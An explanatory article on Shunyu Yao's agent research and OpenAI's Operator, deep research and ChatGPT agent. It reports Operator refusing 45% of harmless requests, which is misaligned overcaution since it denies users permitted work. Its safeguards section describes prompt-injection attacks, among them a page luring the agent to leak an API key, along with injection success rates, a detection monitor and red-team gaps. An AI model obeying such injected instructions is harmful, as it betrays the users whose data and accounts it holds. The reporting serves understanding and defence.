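# Shunyu Yao's agent research at OpenAI, 2024–2025

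## Who is Shunyu Yao, and what is he credited with at OpenAI?

Shunyu Yao (姚顺雨, born in 1998) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on language agents. A language agent uses a language model to choose actions one at a time, each based on the results so far, until a task is finished. Yao studied at Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate at Princeton. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and left in 2025 for the Chinese internet company Tencent, where he is chief AI scientist. OpenAI credited him as a core contributor to two agents it launched while he was there: Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser, and deep research, which searches the web for many minutes and writes a report with citations.

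Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding successful attempts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

Another AI researcher has the same name in Latin letters, but his Chinese name, 姚顺宇, differs in the last character. His homepage lists a Stanford doctorate in theoretical physics, a short spell at Berkeley, RL research at Anthropic that went into Claude 3.7 and the Claude 4 models, and a current post at Google DeepMind. Both men went to Tsinghua and have worked on models that use tools, but their employers distinguish them, since the physicist lists no time at OpenAI.

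### Research before OpenAI

A language model on its own cannot check a fact or change anything in the world. Letting it act fixes that, but the model then has to pick a sensible action from a huge number of options, with only a few examples to imitate. In *Research Statement*, Yao notes that an agent playing an Atari game picks from a few dozen fixed moves, while an agent on the web could type billions of different search queries.

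His best-known method is ReAct, in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the method formally. At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t$, which is everything it has seen and done so far, and picks an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is called a "thought". It doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, so the model can use its own reasoning when it chooses its next action.

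The main experiments involved no training. The researchers showed PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a handful of examples they had written by hand, and then gave it a new problem. In one example, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The agent can search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase within the page, or finish with an answer. The example opens with a thought that sets out the plan, which is to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find that area's elevation. The actions then run as follows, with more thoughts in between.

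| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "Colorado orogeny" | A sentence on mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Search "High Plains" | The name covers two distinct regions |
| 4 | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | Finish | 1,800 to 7,000 ft |

The thoughts should help most at step 3, where the search has returned nothing usable and a model that reasons about the result can reword its query instead of guessing.

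On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same prompts without the thoughts. Chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons but doesn't look anything up, did slightly better than ReAct, at 29.4%. The researchers read 200 of the runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures under chain-of-thought and none under ReAct, but reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain-of-thought. Some of ReAct's errors were loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. The best prompting result, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and using repeated chain-of-thought sampling when it returned no answer. Systems trained specially for the task reached 67.5%.

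The gain was much bigger on tasks that mostly involved acting. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, ReAct won 71% of games with its best set of prompts and averaged 57% over six sets. The best set without thoughts won 45%, and an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each type of task won 37%. Early results also suggested that fine-tuning was a better use of the idea than prompting. With smaller PaLM models, prompted ReAct was the worst of the four methods that Yao and colleagues compared on HotpotQA, but it was the best after they fine-tuned those models on 3,000 successful runs.

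*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. It attributes ReAct's performance in ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the problem, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning and action or the content of the thoughts, and reports that swapping in synonyms was enough to disrupt that performance. This is possible, since the original ALFWorld prompts used examples from the same type of task as the test. But the prompts without thoughts used the same examples and did much worse, which similarity alone does not obviously explain. The criticism also concerns prompting a fixed model, so it does not settle what happens when developers train a model to reason between actions.

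Most of his other Princeton work focused on giving agents realistic tasks. WebShop (2022) is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where an agent must buy an item that fits a written request and is scored only on the item it buys. SWE-bench (2023) turned real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub into tasks in which a model must edit a full code repository and unit tests check the result. SWE-agent (2024) gave language models a software interface designed for them, rather than for people, to do that kind of work. Another benchmark, τ-bench, tests agents that deal with both tools and users.

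These were team projects, and Yao's place in the author order varies. The paper list on his homepage marks him and Howard Chen as equal first authors of WebShop. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang are equal first authors on both SWE-bench, where Yao is fourth of seven, and SWE-agent, where he is fifth of seven.

### The contributor lists

The same homepage, last updated in August 2024, reads "I am a researcher at OpenAI", so he had joined by then. OpenAI released Operator about five months later.

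OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, dated 23 January 2025, credits Yao as one of 18 "Core" contributors. The credits list six "foundational research contributors" above this group and more than a hundred contributors below it. Yao is not among the six leads, most of whom have a stated area, such as overall research for Hyeonwoo Noh and Reiichiro Nakano, and safety and model readiness for Casey Chu.

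OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, dated 2 February 2025, has a similar list with somewhat different headings. It lists Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun as research leads and nine people as foundational contributors, and divides the core contributors into "Research" and "Deployment". Yao is one of the 13 core contributors under "Research", and is again neither a lead nor a foundational contributor.

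Apart from the executives whom OpenAI thanks under "Leadership" on both pages, Yao is the only person listed in the core tier or above for both Operator and deep research. Many others worked on both products, but at a lower tier on one of them. Fulford and Sun, who led deep research, are ordinary contributors on Operator, and Andrew Howell, who is core on Operator, is a deployment contributor on deep research. The Operator page also has a category called "XFN Contributors" (presumably cross-functional), which includes Leo Liu and Minnia Feng, both core on deep research. If that category ranks level with the core, Yao shares the distinction with them.

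His name turns up less often elsewhere:

- It is missing from OpenAI's credits for o1, the company's first reasoning model, which came out in preview in September 2024, just after he arrived.
- It is missing from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), a February release with long, tiered credits.
- It does appear in the credits for o3 and o4-mini, the reasoning models that OpenAI (2025) released in April, but in a single alphabetical list of hundreds of people with no tiers at all.
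- It is missing from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published in August.

If Yao worked on any later OpenAI product, it was most likely ChatGPT agent, which merged Operator with deep research in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists its author as "OpenAI" and names no individuals, so it doesn't show whether he worked on the product.

### Reading the credits

These lists are good evidence for the narrow claim that Yao's part was more than marginal. At each launch, OpenAI itself put him in a small group above the general contributors, and for deep research it classed his work as research.

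The credits are poor evidence for almost anything more specific. OpenAI does not define the tiers on either page. They are not strict ranks, since Aaron Schlesinger and Yash Kumar are listed as both core and leads on Operator, and Hyung Won Chung is listed as both foundational and core on deep research. The names are in roughly alphabetical order, so their position within a tier is not informative. The Operator page doesn't separate research from engineering within its core group, and it gives areas of responsibility only for leads. The credits therefore don't show whether Yao designed training tasks, built evaluations, ran experiments or did something else.

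OpenAI says it trained deep research with the same RL methods as o1. Yao is not in the o1 credits, so there is no documentary basis for calling him an inventor of those methods (though the o1 page also thanks staff it does not name). He also did not bring the idea of a web-browsing agent to OpenAI. Nakano, one of Operator's two overall research leads, was first author of WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, and the ReAct paper discusses WebGPT as earlier work. My best guess from the dates is that deep research and Operator had both started before Yao was in a position to found either, which would fit his being a core and not a foundational contributor.

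### His own account and the press

Others have credited Yao with more than he has claimed himself. A copy of his homepage on another site, marked as last updated in February 2025, lists the Computer-Using Agent (the model behind Operator) and deep research at the top of his selected work. For both, Yao gives the author as "OpenAI" and doesn't describe his own role, whereas every academic paper below them has a full author list.

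MIT Technology Review's *Shunyu Yao*, a profile for its list of innovators under 35, calls him a "core contributor" to the two agents, which matches OpenAI's wording. The line under his name goes further, crediting him with "driving breakthroughs in general system operations and knowledge-intensive applications", but the credits don't single him out as the driver of either product. The profile also presents SWE-bench as something he developed, without mentioning the two first authors.

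News reports tend to turn the tier into a job title. Yu (2026), writing for the news site EyeShenzhen, describes Yao as "a core researcher on the team" who focused on agents. This is close to the deep research heading, but it doesn't specify which team or how many other people had the same standing. The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencents LLM team* calls him a "senior researcher". He may have been one, but OpenAI's lists give no job titles and his homepage says only "researcher".

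### Leaving for Tencent

News of his departure came out in September 2025. The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* relays a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Tencent had hired him to work on building AI into its existing services. Neither OpenAI nor Yao commented. According to The Decoder, Tencent used its official WeChat channel to deny a claim in the Chinese media about the terms of the hire, but did not deny the hire itself.

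Tencent announced in December 2025 that it had appointed him chief AI scientist in the office of its chief executive and president, reporting to the president, Martin Lau. Reports differ on when he started. 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, says he joined in December. The Standard says he left OpenAI in September, and a headline by Osawa in The Information, citing a source, also puts his move to Tencent in that month. Most likely, he moved in September, after roughly thirteen months at OpenAI, and Tencent made his position public in December.

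## How did Operator and deep research work, and how well?

OpenAI released Operator and deep research ten days apart in early 2025. It trained both with RL, and both could work through a long web task without step-by-step instructions. Operator could click and type on a live page, so it could fill in forms and place orders, while deep research could read pages and run code but couldn't act on a site. The results below are the work of the teams that built the two agents, not of Yao individually. The scores are nearly two years old, and current models do much better.

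### The Computer-Using Agent

Operator ran on the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), which combined the image understanding of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, with reasoning learned through RL. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop with three steps:

1. A screenshot of the current screen goes into the model's context.
2. The model writes out its reasoning about what to do next, based on the new screenshot and on earlier screenshots and actions.
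3. It clicks, scrolls or types, and the loop starts again.

The loop stops when the model judges the task complete or when user input is required, for instance to log in or solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out).

Programs usually reach a website through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the site's owner provides for other software. An agent that relies on APIs needs a separate connection for each service and can't use a site that has no API. CUA needed only a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, which OpenAI calls a universal interface, so in principle it could use any site or program that a person could.

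The drawback was that CUA had to read everything from a picture of the screen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published at launch, describes a test in which Operator had to find a particular Ebola genome in an online archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never got the letters right. It had the same trouble with API keys and Bitcoin wallet addresses, which it almost always read off the screen instead of copying and pasting. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, which presumably took the test through text commands.

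OpenAI trained CUA in two stages. Supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, taught it to read a screen and click accurately. Some of the examples came from people demonstrating tasks on a computer. RL then taught it to reason, correct its errors and cope with surprises.

The first stage was essential, because RL has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds. In *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Casey Chu, one of Operator's leads, said that a model must already manage basic tasks before RL begins, and that the team had spent two or three years getting to that point. OpenAI had tried to train agents on raw mouse and keyboard actions as early as 2017, in a project called World of Bits, with little success. Chu attributed the improvement since then to scale, and guessed that training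 now used about 100,000 times as much computing power.

### Operator's scores

OpenAI tested CUA on three benchmarks. OSWorld covers whole operating systems, such as Windows and Ubuntu. WebArena uses offline copies of shops, forums and similar sites, and WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps.

| Benchmark | CUA, January 2025 | Previous best, universal interface | Previous best, web-only agents | Human |
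|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

CUA's large gains were over other systems that worked through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Compared with agents built specially for the web, it was one point ahead on WebArena and level on WebVoyager. A general method had caught up with specialized ones, which is a real achievement, but web agents as a whole had barely improved. CUA's 87% on WebVoyager is less impressive than it looks, since OpenAI notes that most of the tasks are relatively simple. On the two harder benchmarks, CUA scored below people, by 20 points on WebArena and 34 on OSWorld, though its OSWorld score rose when OpenAI allowed it more steps per task.

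OpenAI also ran eight prompts ten times each, because an average over many tasks doesn't show whether an agent can do the same task twice.

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Find a bear habitat map on Britannica, then compare three species | 10 |
| Enter a shopping list in Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of 1990s hits | 10 |
| Look for a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
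| Find a London concert hall on Tagvenue, with detailed hints | 8 |
| Enter and format text in an online HTML editor | 4 |
| Find the same concert hall, with fewer hints | 3 |
| Find an energy-efficient townhouse in Seattle on Redfin | 3 |

Both concert hall prompts asked for room for 150 people on 22 February 2025, under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. One prompt also gave an end time and told CUA to look in the site's filters. CUA succeeded in eight of ten attempts with that prompt and three of ten with the other. The sample is small, and a gap this big would appear by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test), but it fits OpenAI's more general remark that reliability depended on how the user worded the task.

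Even an agent that succeeds eight times out of ten would succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The measure pass^k captures this kind of unreliability. OpenAI chose the eight prompts to illustrate known strengths and weaknesses, so they don't give an overall success rate.

### Safeguards

An agent that can send email and spend money can do damage that a chatbot can't. OpenAI sorted the dangers by their origin: the user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a mistake, or a website might attack it. (Yao is one of 39 people whom OpenAI thanks for contributing to the system card, but it doesn't describe what any of them did.)

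To measure mistakes, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday use. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

Operator's main defense was to ask the user for confirmation before it sent, bought or deleted something. In a test with 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but OpenAI must be assuming that users read what they approve. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" also paused the task when the user became inactive or left the page. Operator handed control to the user for entering passwords and card details, and took no screenshots while the user was in control.

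Operator refused 97% of harmful tasks in an internal test, and 94% of tasks that OpenAI considered too risky for an early release, such as bank transactions. But it also refused 45% of the harmless requests in a standard test of ordinary chat requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

The least familiar danger was prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden hostile instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user. OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. With no defenses, the model was fooled by 62% of them. The rate was 47% with warnings in its prompt and 23% after further training. A separate model monitored the screen and paused the task if it detected an attack. It caught 99% of 77 attempts, and 90% of its alarms on that test were correct. On 13,704 normal screens it raised 46 false alarms, or about one in 300.

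These figures show how well the defenses handled attacks that OpenAI already knew about. During one red-teaming session (a test in which people try to break the system), new attacks exposed gaps in the monitor. OpenAI raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day, but the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks until then.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in the January version of Operator with one based on o3, its newer reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). Needless refusals on the agent tests fell from 30% to 13%, and confirmations rose from 92% to 94%, but susceptibility to prompt injection fell only from 23% to 20%.

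### Deep research

Deep research used an early version of o3 that OpenAI had adapted for browsing and data analysis. Each report took 5 to 30 minutes.

OpenAI trained deep research with end-to-end RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. "End-to-end" means the reward depends on how the whole run turns out. Suppose the model searches, opens a page, finds nothing useful, goes back, tries different words and reaches the right answer. RL makes the choices in that run more likely in future, including the choice to go back, so nobody has to write a rule for when to abandon a page. According to OpenAI, the model learned this way to plan multi-step searches, backtrack, and change course in response to what it found. It could also analyze data and draw graphs in Python, read uploaded files, and cite specific sentences or passages from its sources.

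Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, while OpenAI's o1 scored 9.1%. Deep research was the only model in OpenAI's comparison marked as having browsing and Python, so the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from those tools and how much from the model.

The gain was smaller on GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that call for browsing and other tools.

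| GAIA | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 63.64% |
| Deep research, one attempt | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.6% | 67.36% |
| Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |

In a footnote, OpenAI says that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online and that it blocked several websites to keep the test fair. An agent that searches the web could look up the answers, and copies may remain on sites OpenAI didn't block. Because the lead on a single attempt was under four points, even a few leaked answers could affect the comparison.

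OpenAI also tested deep research on internal expert-level tasks. The pass rate rose with the number of tool calls allowed, and it was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours the task would take a person. OpenAI concludes that the tasks that are difficult for models differ from those that are time-consuming for people. This is plausible for a search agent. Collecting a hundred figures from public web pages would take a person all day but is mostly repetition, while a short question may require expert judgment. But outsiders can't check the finding because the tasks and estimates are OpenAI's own.

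OpenAI acknowledged that deep research sometimes made up facts or drew wrong inferences, though less often than existing ChatGPT models by its internal measurements. It also said the agent could struggle to tell authoritative sources from rumors and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025), an outside test published less than three weeks after the launch, also found these last two problems. The agent often gave wrong answers confidently and frequently chose company blogs or search-engine spam over better sources. These are serious faults in a product whose selling point is a cited report, because a citation to an unreliable page gives a claim little support.

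Deep research couldn't make purchases, but reading web pages still carried risks. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) lists prompt injection among the main ones. For example, an attacker could try to get the agent to request a web address containing a secret from the user's conversation, such as an API key. OpenAI responded with more safety training and with system restrictions meant to keep data from leaking even if an attack succeeded.

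### The merger and the current agents

The two teams soon noticed that Operator handled buttons and images well but was poor at reading long articles, while deep research was the reverse. Chu told Sequoia Capital that many people were giving Operator research tasks, or mixed ones such as researching a trip and then booking it. Isa Fulford, who co-led deep research, said its users' biggest requests included access to paywalled sources, which required a browser that could log in.

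Fulford said deep research had a research team of three or four people for most of its existence, and Chu said CUA had one of around six to eight. Separate engineering and product teams worked alongside them. The launch credits name far more core contributors, so the fact that they list Yao among them doesn't show that he was on either research team.

OpenAI launched the combined product, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes the agent's model as part of the o3 family. The agent had a virtual computer with a fast text browser like deep research's, a visual browser like Operator's, and a terminal for running code. These tools shared files, so the agent could download a spreadsheet in the browser and edit it in the terminal.

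The team reused the training method from o1 and deep research. They gave the model all the tools and a set of hard tasks, and rewarded it for finishing them correctly and efficiently, without telling it which tool to use when. Edward Sun, another member of the team, said this works reliably on any task whose result the team can grade. The training was hard to run because it used a huge number of virtual machines that all visited the internet at once, and some runs failed. Small tasks also remained difficult, and Fulford said the hardest task of all was picking a date from a calendar menu.

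The combined agent did much better than deep research, and later models have gone further still.

| Benchmark | Deep research | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Best score listed by OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 26.6% | 41.6% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 51.5% | 68.9% | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The last column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which compares that model with others, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the records may be higher now. OpenAI took stronger precautions against leaked answers when it tested ChatGPT agent. It used a second model to check everything the agent's tools returned, and counted an attempt as wrong if the agent seemed to have found the answer ready-made.

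Current OSWorld scores are harder to compare with CUA's 38.1% because developers now report results on a new version, OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks include filing an expense claim and filling in a visa application. On Steel.dev's public leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score, 77.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 72.6%. Both scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Under strict scoring, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 41.7%. Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for both of Claude Fable 5.1's scores. Steel.dev warns against comparing partial scores with pass rates on the original benchmark, so GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% doesn't mean that it has matched the human score of 72.4% on that benchmark.

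Like Operator, ChatGPT agent is no longer available. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* sends users to ChatGPT Work, an agent OpenAI launched in July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours across a user's apps and files. On a desktop computer it can also click and type in other programs, as CUA did. Deep research kept its own name for longer, and OpenAI was still adding features to it in February 2026.

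The newest agents also start work on their own. In the podcast about the July 2025 launch, Fulford said users still had to start every task, and that future agents should do things for people without being asked. OpenAI now sells such agents under the name Dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), published by the technology news site The Deep View, reports that Dots were exclusive to the Pro plan when they launched in September 2026. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan.

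## What did he say about how agents are built, and how does it connect to the products?

While at OpenAI, Yao explained how he thought agents should be built in a podcast interview in autumn 2024 and an essay in April 2025. The interview came out months before either product and is almost entirely about his Princeton research. The essay names both products as results of a general recipe for training agents. Neither the interview nor the essay describes what he did on the teams that built them.

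### Reasoning as a tool

Latent Space's *Language Agents* is a 90-minute conversation between Yao, the podcast's two hosts and Harrison Chase of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Yao traced his main idea to text adventure games such as Zork, where the player reads a description of a scene and types a command. The standard approach was reinforcement learning, in which an agent tried commands for millions of steps and learned one game without understanding any of the language. A person who meets a monster reasons that they need the sword and that it is through the wooden door, which rules out most other commands. Yao wanted agents to reason this way too. He built a prototype around November 2021, but it didn't work well because the games were too hard. The idea succeeded after he became an intern at Google and tried it on Wikipedia questions and simpler games.

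"Thinking can be an extra tool", Yao told the hosts. He thought ReAct made two contributions. It showed that one general method could handle many environments, at a time when language researchers were designing a separate pipeline for each task. It also paired reasoning with tool use, which he thought mattered most when a tool was unlike anything in the model's training data. He said a web agent and an agent that calls Python functions differ only in their tools, though people see them as very different things.

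He also distinguished between tasks by how much failure they allow. Someone looking for a mathematical proof can try a hundred times and needs only one success. An agent that books a ticket for a waiting customer has to be quick and get it right 99 times out of 100. Slow methods that explore many lines of reasoning suit the proof. Yao suggested that, for tasks like booking the ticket, these methods be used only to produce good solutions for training the model, which would then run in a simple loop.

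### Interfaces for agents

Yao thought the tools mattered more than the design of the agent itself. He said making them good and reliable was "probably like 90% of the whole agent", and he thought no amount of clever planning would make up for bad tools.

His example was SWE-agent, the coding system from Princeton. An ordinary text terminal gives no feedback after an edit, so a model can break a file and carry on without noticing. The researchers changed the terminal so that it reported any syntax error the edit had introduced. Yao's principle was to treat agents as designers treat human customers, by trying an interface on them, seeing where they go wrong, and fixing the interface. He thought these experiments would also teach researchers how agents differ from humans. People have a small working memory, so their software shows them a little at a time over many steps. A language model can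 take in a hundred search results at once and pick out what it needs, so it should get more information in fewer steps.

The Computer-Using Agent (CUA) took nearly the opposite approach and worked on pages designed for people. The drawback showed when it failed to copy a genome sequence, which would have been trivial with a text interface. But CUA could use websites that nobody had adapted for agents, which is a good reason to accept a worse interface. Yao's position allowed for this, since he told the podcast that people should work on interfaces for humans, for agents and for both.

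ChatGPT agent, the July 2025 merger of the two products, fits his argument better, since it had a text browser and a terminal as well as the visual browser. But the merger happened because Operator was bad at reading long articles, which anyone using it could see without Yao's theory.

He was also interested in how agents should communicate with people, including when and how often they should ask questions. Operator raised a version of this problem because it asked for confirmation before buying or sending anything. Sequoia Capital describes ChatGPT agent as asking clarifying questions during long tasks. Any team building such a product would naturally think about this, so the overlap is weak evidence of his influence.

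### Training on what agents do

Near the end of the interview, a host asked Yao where he would start if he had a perfect environment and wanted a better model for agents. He said he would start with data. People publish the answer they found but rarely the searches, dead ends and corrections that led to it, so a model trained on internet text sees few examples of an agent at work.

He had once suggested to his manager at Google that the company hire as many people as possible to search the web and write down everything they thought and looked up. He now saw that people find it hard to put their thoughts into words without training, but he still liked the idea as a thought experiment. If one could record everything everyone thinks and does on a computer, and train a model on the successful attempts, he believed the result should be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can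 match people across most kinds of work. One of the hosts, Swyx, disagreed.

His lesser-known paper FireAct, which conferences had rejected a couple of times, was a more practical version. The method runs several kinds of agent on varied tasks, keeps the runs that reach a correct answer, and trains a model on them. Ideally, the model learns to use simple methods on easy tasks and elaborate ones on hard tasks. Yao said the bottleneck was a shortage of varied, high-quality tasks.

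FireAct trains a model to imitate successful runs that researchers have already collected. OpenAI trained deep research with RL, which is similar, but the model makes its own attempts and the rewards change what it tries next. Both methods need tasks with checkable results, so the bottleneck Yao described applies to both.

He also wanted agents to make more of their own choices. For memory, he proposed giving an agent several ways to store information, much as people choose between a notebook and Google Docs, and letting it learn which to use. Chase preferred to let developers choose, at least for now, because they needed the control. For tools, the ChatGPT agent team later took the approach Yao favored and used RL to teach the model when to use each one.

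Yao came close to describing a product once, late in the conversation, when Chase mentioned agents that look up companies and their funding for sales teams. Yao replied that PhD-level research was still elusive, but that repetitive, entry-level research ought to be more automated. OpenAI released deep research about four months later. Yao may already have known of the project when he spoke, but he was responding to Chase's example and said nothing about OpenAI's plans.

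### The recipe in "The Second Half"

By April 2025 both products were out, and Yao's arguments were about training rather than prompts. He based *The Second Half* on talks he had given at Stanford and Columbia. In the acknowledgements, he says he had deep research read his slides and write a draft. He doesn't say how much of the draft he kept, so the essay is a reliable guide to his views, though some of the wording may not be his.

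Yao says the first half of AI was about inventing methods and models, and that it ended because "RL finally works", or more precisely, "RL finally generalizes". He says a single recipe can now handle software engineering, creative writing, math at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, mouse-and-keyboard control, and long-form question answering. The last two match CUA and deep research. The recipe combines massive language pre-training, plenty of data and computing power, and the idea of reasoning and acting.

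His argument for the recipe starts from three components of RL. The algorithm is the rule by which an agent learns from rewards. The environment is the world the agent acts in, including the actions it can take. The priors are whatever the agent knows before RL begins. He says researchers spent decades on algorithms and treated the environment and priors as fixed or minimal. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has almost nothing on either.

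Deep RL, which trains large neural networks, then showed that an algorithm's success often depended on the environment. So OpenAI's early plan was to turn every digital task into an environment, which it hoped a good enough algorithm could then solve. It built Gym, a collection of games for training agents, and then World of Bits and Universe, which were attempts to turn the internet and the computer into games too. OpenAI did very well on the video game Dota and on controlling a robotic hand, but it never came close to solving computer use, and an agent trained in one domain couldn't transfer its skill to another.

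Yao's explanation is that these agents had no useful priors. Language pre-training supplied those priors, which let OpenAI fine-tune language models into WebGPT, which browsed the web, and ChatGPT. But pre-training helped much less with games and computer control, which are further from ordinary internet text. Yao had run into this in 2019 with CALM, which he calls the first agent built on a pre-trained language model. It needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single text game, and what it learned didn't carry over to new games.

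The last step is to add reasoning to the agent's actions. Yao admits that this looks like a bad deal in classical RL theory. In his example, one of two boxes contains a million dollars, so a random choice is worth half a million on average. Adding $n$ empty boxes lowers the average to $1/(n+2)$ of a million, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because there is no limit to their number and none of them directly earns a reward. He answers that the agent has seen such boxes before, in all kinds of games, and that opening them prepares it to choose the right one.

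The analogy makes his case look weaker than it is. In the puzzle, opening an empty box uses up the only turn, but an agent can still act after having a thought. The thought takes some time and may improve the next action. Adding unlimited possible thoughts is therefore harmless as long as the model can judge fairly well which ones are worth having, which it can learn from pre-training on human writing. Yao apologizes for not fully making sense of the point and says it may need another essay.

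He concludes that once priors and reasoning are in place, the choice of algorithm may matter least. He then lists what the recipe has produced: "Thus we have o-series, R1, deep research, computer-using agent".

Operator lead Casey Chu largely supported this account in a discussion with Sequoia Capital, but attributed the later success to scale. Yao's essay, however, omits the supervised stage of CUA's training, which taught the model to read a screen and click before RL began. Language pre-training and reasoning were therefore not enough for mouse-and-keyboard control, and OpenAI had to build some of the priors specifically for it. This makes the recipe less uniform than Yao suggests.

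### Whose links are they?

Yao himself draws the link from the recipe to the two products. He also refers readers to ReAct for the original story of reasoning in agents, so he sees his own work as one source of the recipe, but he doesn't say that either team started from ReAct. By "we have" he means the whole field, not just himself and his colleagues, because his list includes R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

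Readers have drawn other links between Yao's research and OpenAI's products. CUA's loop of looking at the screen, reasoning and acting has the same form as ReAct, but that form was widely used by 2025. Yao had already said in the interview that reasoning before a tool call was standard practice. The podcast's hosts wrote that OpenAI's hiring of Yao and another researcher, Noam Brown, suggested more interest in combining reasoning with tools. That was a reasonable guess about the company's direction, but it wasn't evidence of what Yao would do there. When they asked whether OpenAI's work on improving SWE-bench was tied to his joining, he called it a coincidence.

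Readers could also easily attribute a quotation from "the Shunyu Yao interview" to the wrong man. Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), who hosts a Chinese interview show, has interviewed two researchers with that name, both of whom work on AI models. *Yao Shunyu* is Zhang's interview with the physicist at Google DeepMind, and it mentions that the former OpenAI researcher had appeared earlier.

### Does RL generalize?

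"RL finally generalizes" could mean that one training method works in many domains, provided that developers train the model in each of them. It could also mean that a model trained in some domains gets better at others. The essay needs the first claim for its recipe, but it makes the second as well. Yao complains that the old agents didn't transfer, and says the next o-series model might improve a task by 30% "without explicitly targeting it", while a method invented for that task adds 5%. (These are illustrative figures, not measurements.)

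Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before moving to the coding company Cursor, disputes the second claim. In Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he argues that RL doesn't generalize beyond the training distribution, the range of tasks the model practiced on.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build RL environments for AI companies, to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might ever need, so a model that learned as they do wouldn't either. That companies buy these environments suggests that models' skills transfer poorly, but a company might pay for practice on valuable tasks even if skills transferred fairly well, because direct practice would still help. Patel is also arguing about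 how close AGI is, and Yao's recipe could be sound without AGI being near.

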